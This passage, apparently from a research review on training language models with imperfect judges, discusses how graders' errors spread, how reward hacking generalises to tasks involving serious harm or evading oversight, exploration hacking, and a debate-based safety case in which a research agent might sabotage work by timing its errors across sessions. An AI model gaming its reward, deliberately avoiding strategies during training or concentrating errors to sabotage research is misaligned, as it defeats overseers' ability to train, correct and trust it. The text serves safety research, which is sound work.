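When a judge wrongly accepted answers, the effect on the policy was mostly limited to those same questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on its labels 34 points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, so the policy had no pattern to learn. After the policy was trained, the grader accepted about 84% of its wrong answers on training questions and 35% to 36% on new ones, as expected by chance.

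A grader's knowledge transferred poorly too. The baseline was an untrained policy that samples 32 answers to each question and abstains on the questions where they agree least. Its abstention rate was matched to the trained policy's. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, scored 0.3 points above it, which is within the noise. Training mostly taught the policy to act on its own uncertainty in a single attempt, and better-informed labels added about one corrected answer per 100 questions.

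Better labels can improve factual recall only so much, because a reward for one fact carries little information about another. This limit may not apply to calculation or programming, where the same method can solve many problems.

It also seems to conflict with the math experiments of Zhou and Wang, in which convincing errors spread to new problems. But an answer of a few words can't vary much in how persuasively it is written. When Yue and Vance rewarded length, a feature of form, it spread to new questions in all eight runs. Their KL penalty probably also limited other changes. Without it, 22% to 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by half in two runs with a lenient judge.

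Since the grader's knowledge added so little, the researchers tried a grader with none. They rewarded the answer that at least 20 of the untrained policy's 32 samples agreed on. If there was no such answer, they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over six combinations of policy and dataset, the trained policies scored 0.2 points lower than those trained with the answer key (95% interval −1.1 to 0.7), and they refused only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals. Fixing the votes before training also avoids the feedback that caused collapse in longer majority-vote runs, but it does not protect against overconfidence. On one dataset, Qwen was right only half the time when 29 of 32 samples agreed, and its trained policy scored 3.4 points lower than the one trained with the answer key. Choosing the cutoff therefore still requires some labeled questions.

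### Hacking that spreads to other tasks

A policy that learns to exploit errors in one task might also behave worse in tasks where nobody rewarded it for that. Yue and Vance cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that gaming strategies can generalize across settings.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models on examples of hacks that do minor harm raised their rate of successful hacking on tasks where the hack does serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of successful hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. Hacking generalised more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

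The tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the models may have learned to recognize that structure. Human reviewers found that 88% of the scenarios meant to allow a hack worked as intended. The models were also trained by imitating hacks, and a policy that discovers hacks through a judge's errors might generalize differently.

How far hacking spreads depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, training models on some types and testing them on others. After this training, GPT-OSS models hacked much more on the types they hadn't been trained on. Qwen 3 models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked for hacks, and they were slow to learn hacking through reinforcement learning. Many of the training experiments on judges use Qwen models, so they may understate how widely hacking would spread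 in other model families.

False positives therefore do harm that accuracy on the training task does not show. A developer could stop training before accuracy falls and still have a policy that is more likely to hack elsewhere. To check for this, the developer would need to test the policy on other tasks, including ones where a hack is possible but the training judge was never involved.

### What a safety argument has to add

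A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate training. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims:

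1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. During deployment, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this deployment.

Better labels matter mainly for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in human judgments to average out over training, but worry about systematic ones. They also need a debate format in which a dishonest debater cannot win with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. Kenton and colleagues' gains from a learning critic are encouraging, but they come from math problems and do not establish a limit on the error rate.

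The first claim depends on adequate exploration. A policy that never tries a good strategy gets no reward for it, however accurate the judge is. A capable policy might avoid certain strategies on purpose so that training does not reinforce them, which is called *exploration hacking*. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably not relying on the opponent to hold back. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee adequate exploration. They also point out that more exploration is not necessarily better if the reward is bad. More exploration would also help the policy find flaws in the judge.

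For the third claim, they propose to continue training during deployment. Debates would assess every answer and action, and the agent would be retrained at regular intervals, so that it could not behave well in training and then differently for long. This addresses goal misgeneralization by bringing new situations into training as they arise. The cost of errors, compared with an agent that always acts as intended, then grows no faster than a constant times

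ρk√T + ρε′T,

where T is the number of decisions, k is the number of decisions between updates, and ρ is the most harm a single decision can do. Dividing by T gives the cost per decision, ρk/√T + ρε′. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not. Continued training can therefore correct a policy that has drifted, but it cannot correct errors in the labels.

The fourth claim is about the deployment. In the sketch, the agent works in an isolated data center for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a research paper, and is then reset. Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotage needs at least Z bad actions in one session. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions with an error rate of 1%, and Z is 10. If the errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in a session is about 1 in 25,000. But 100 sessions would contain about 200 errors, and a policy that could choose when to err could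 put 10 of them in each of 20 sessions without raising its average error rate. Buhl and colleagues therefore also need evidence that sessions cannot coordinate.

As a further safeguard, a trained checker would debate each paper several times, and the company would use only the papers that passed every time. Like repeated verdicts, repeated debates would catch few papers that exploit a consistent blind spot.

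An average error rate can also hide where the errors fall, as the lost capitals show. A policy could stay within ε overall and still fail on most questions of one kind, so the evidence for the second and third claims would have to break errors down by kind of task. It would also need updating whenever training changed the agent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for AI, stresses that safety engineers treat safety cases as documents that change over time, and objects to turning them into fixed standards.

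Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. Even if researchers filled its gaps, it would cover only settings where it takes many errors to cause harm. Where a single action could be catastrophic, retraining afterward would be too late, so the developer would need evidence that the policy behaves well in situations that did not appear in training.
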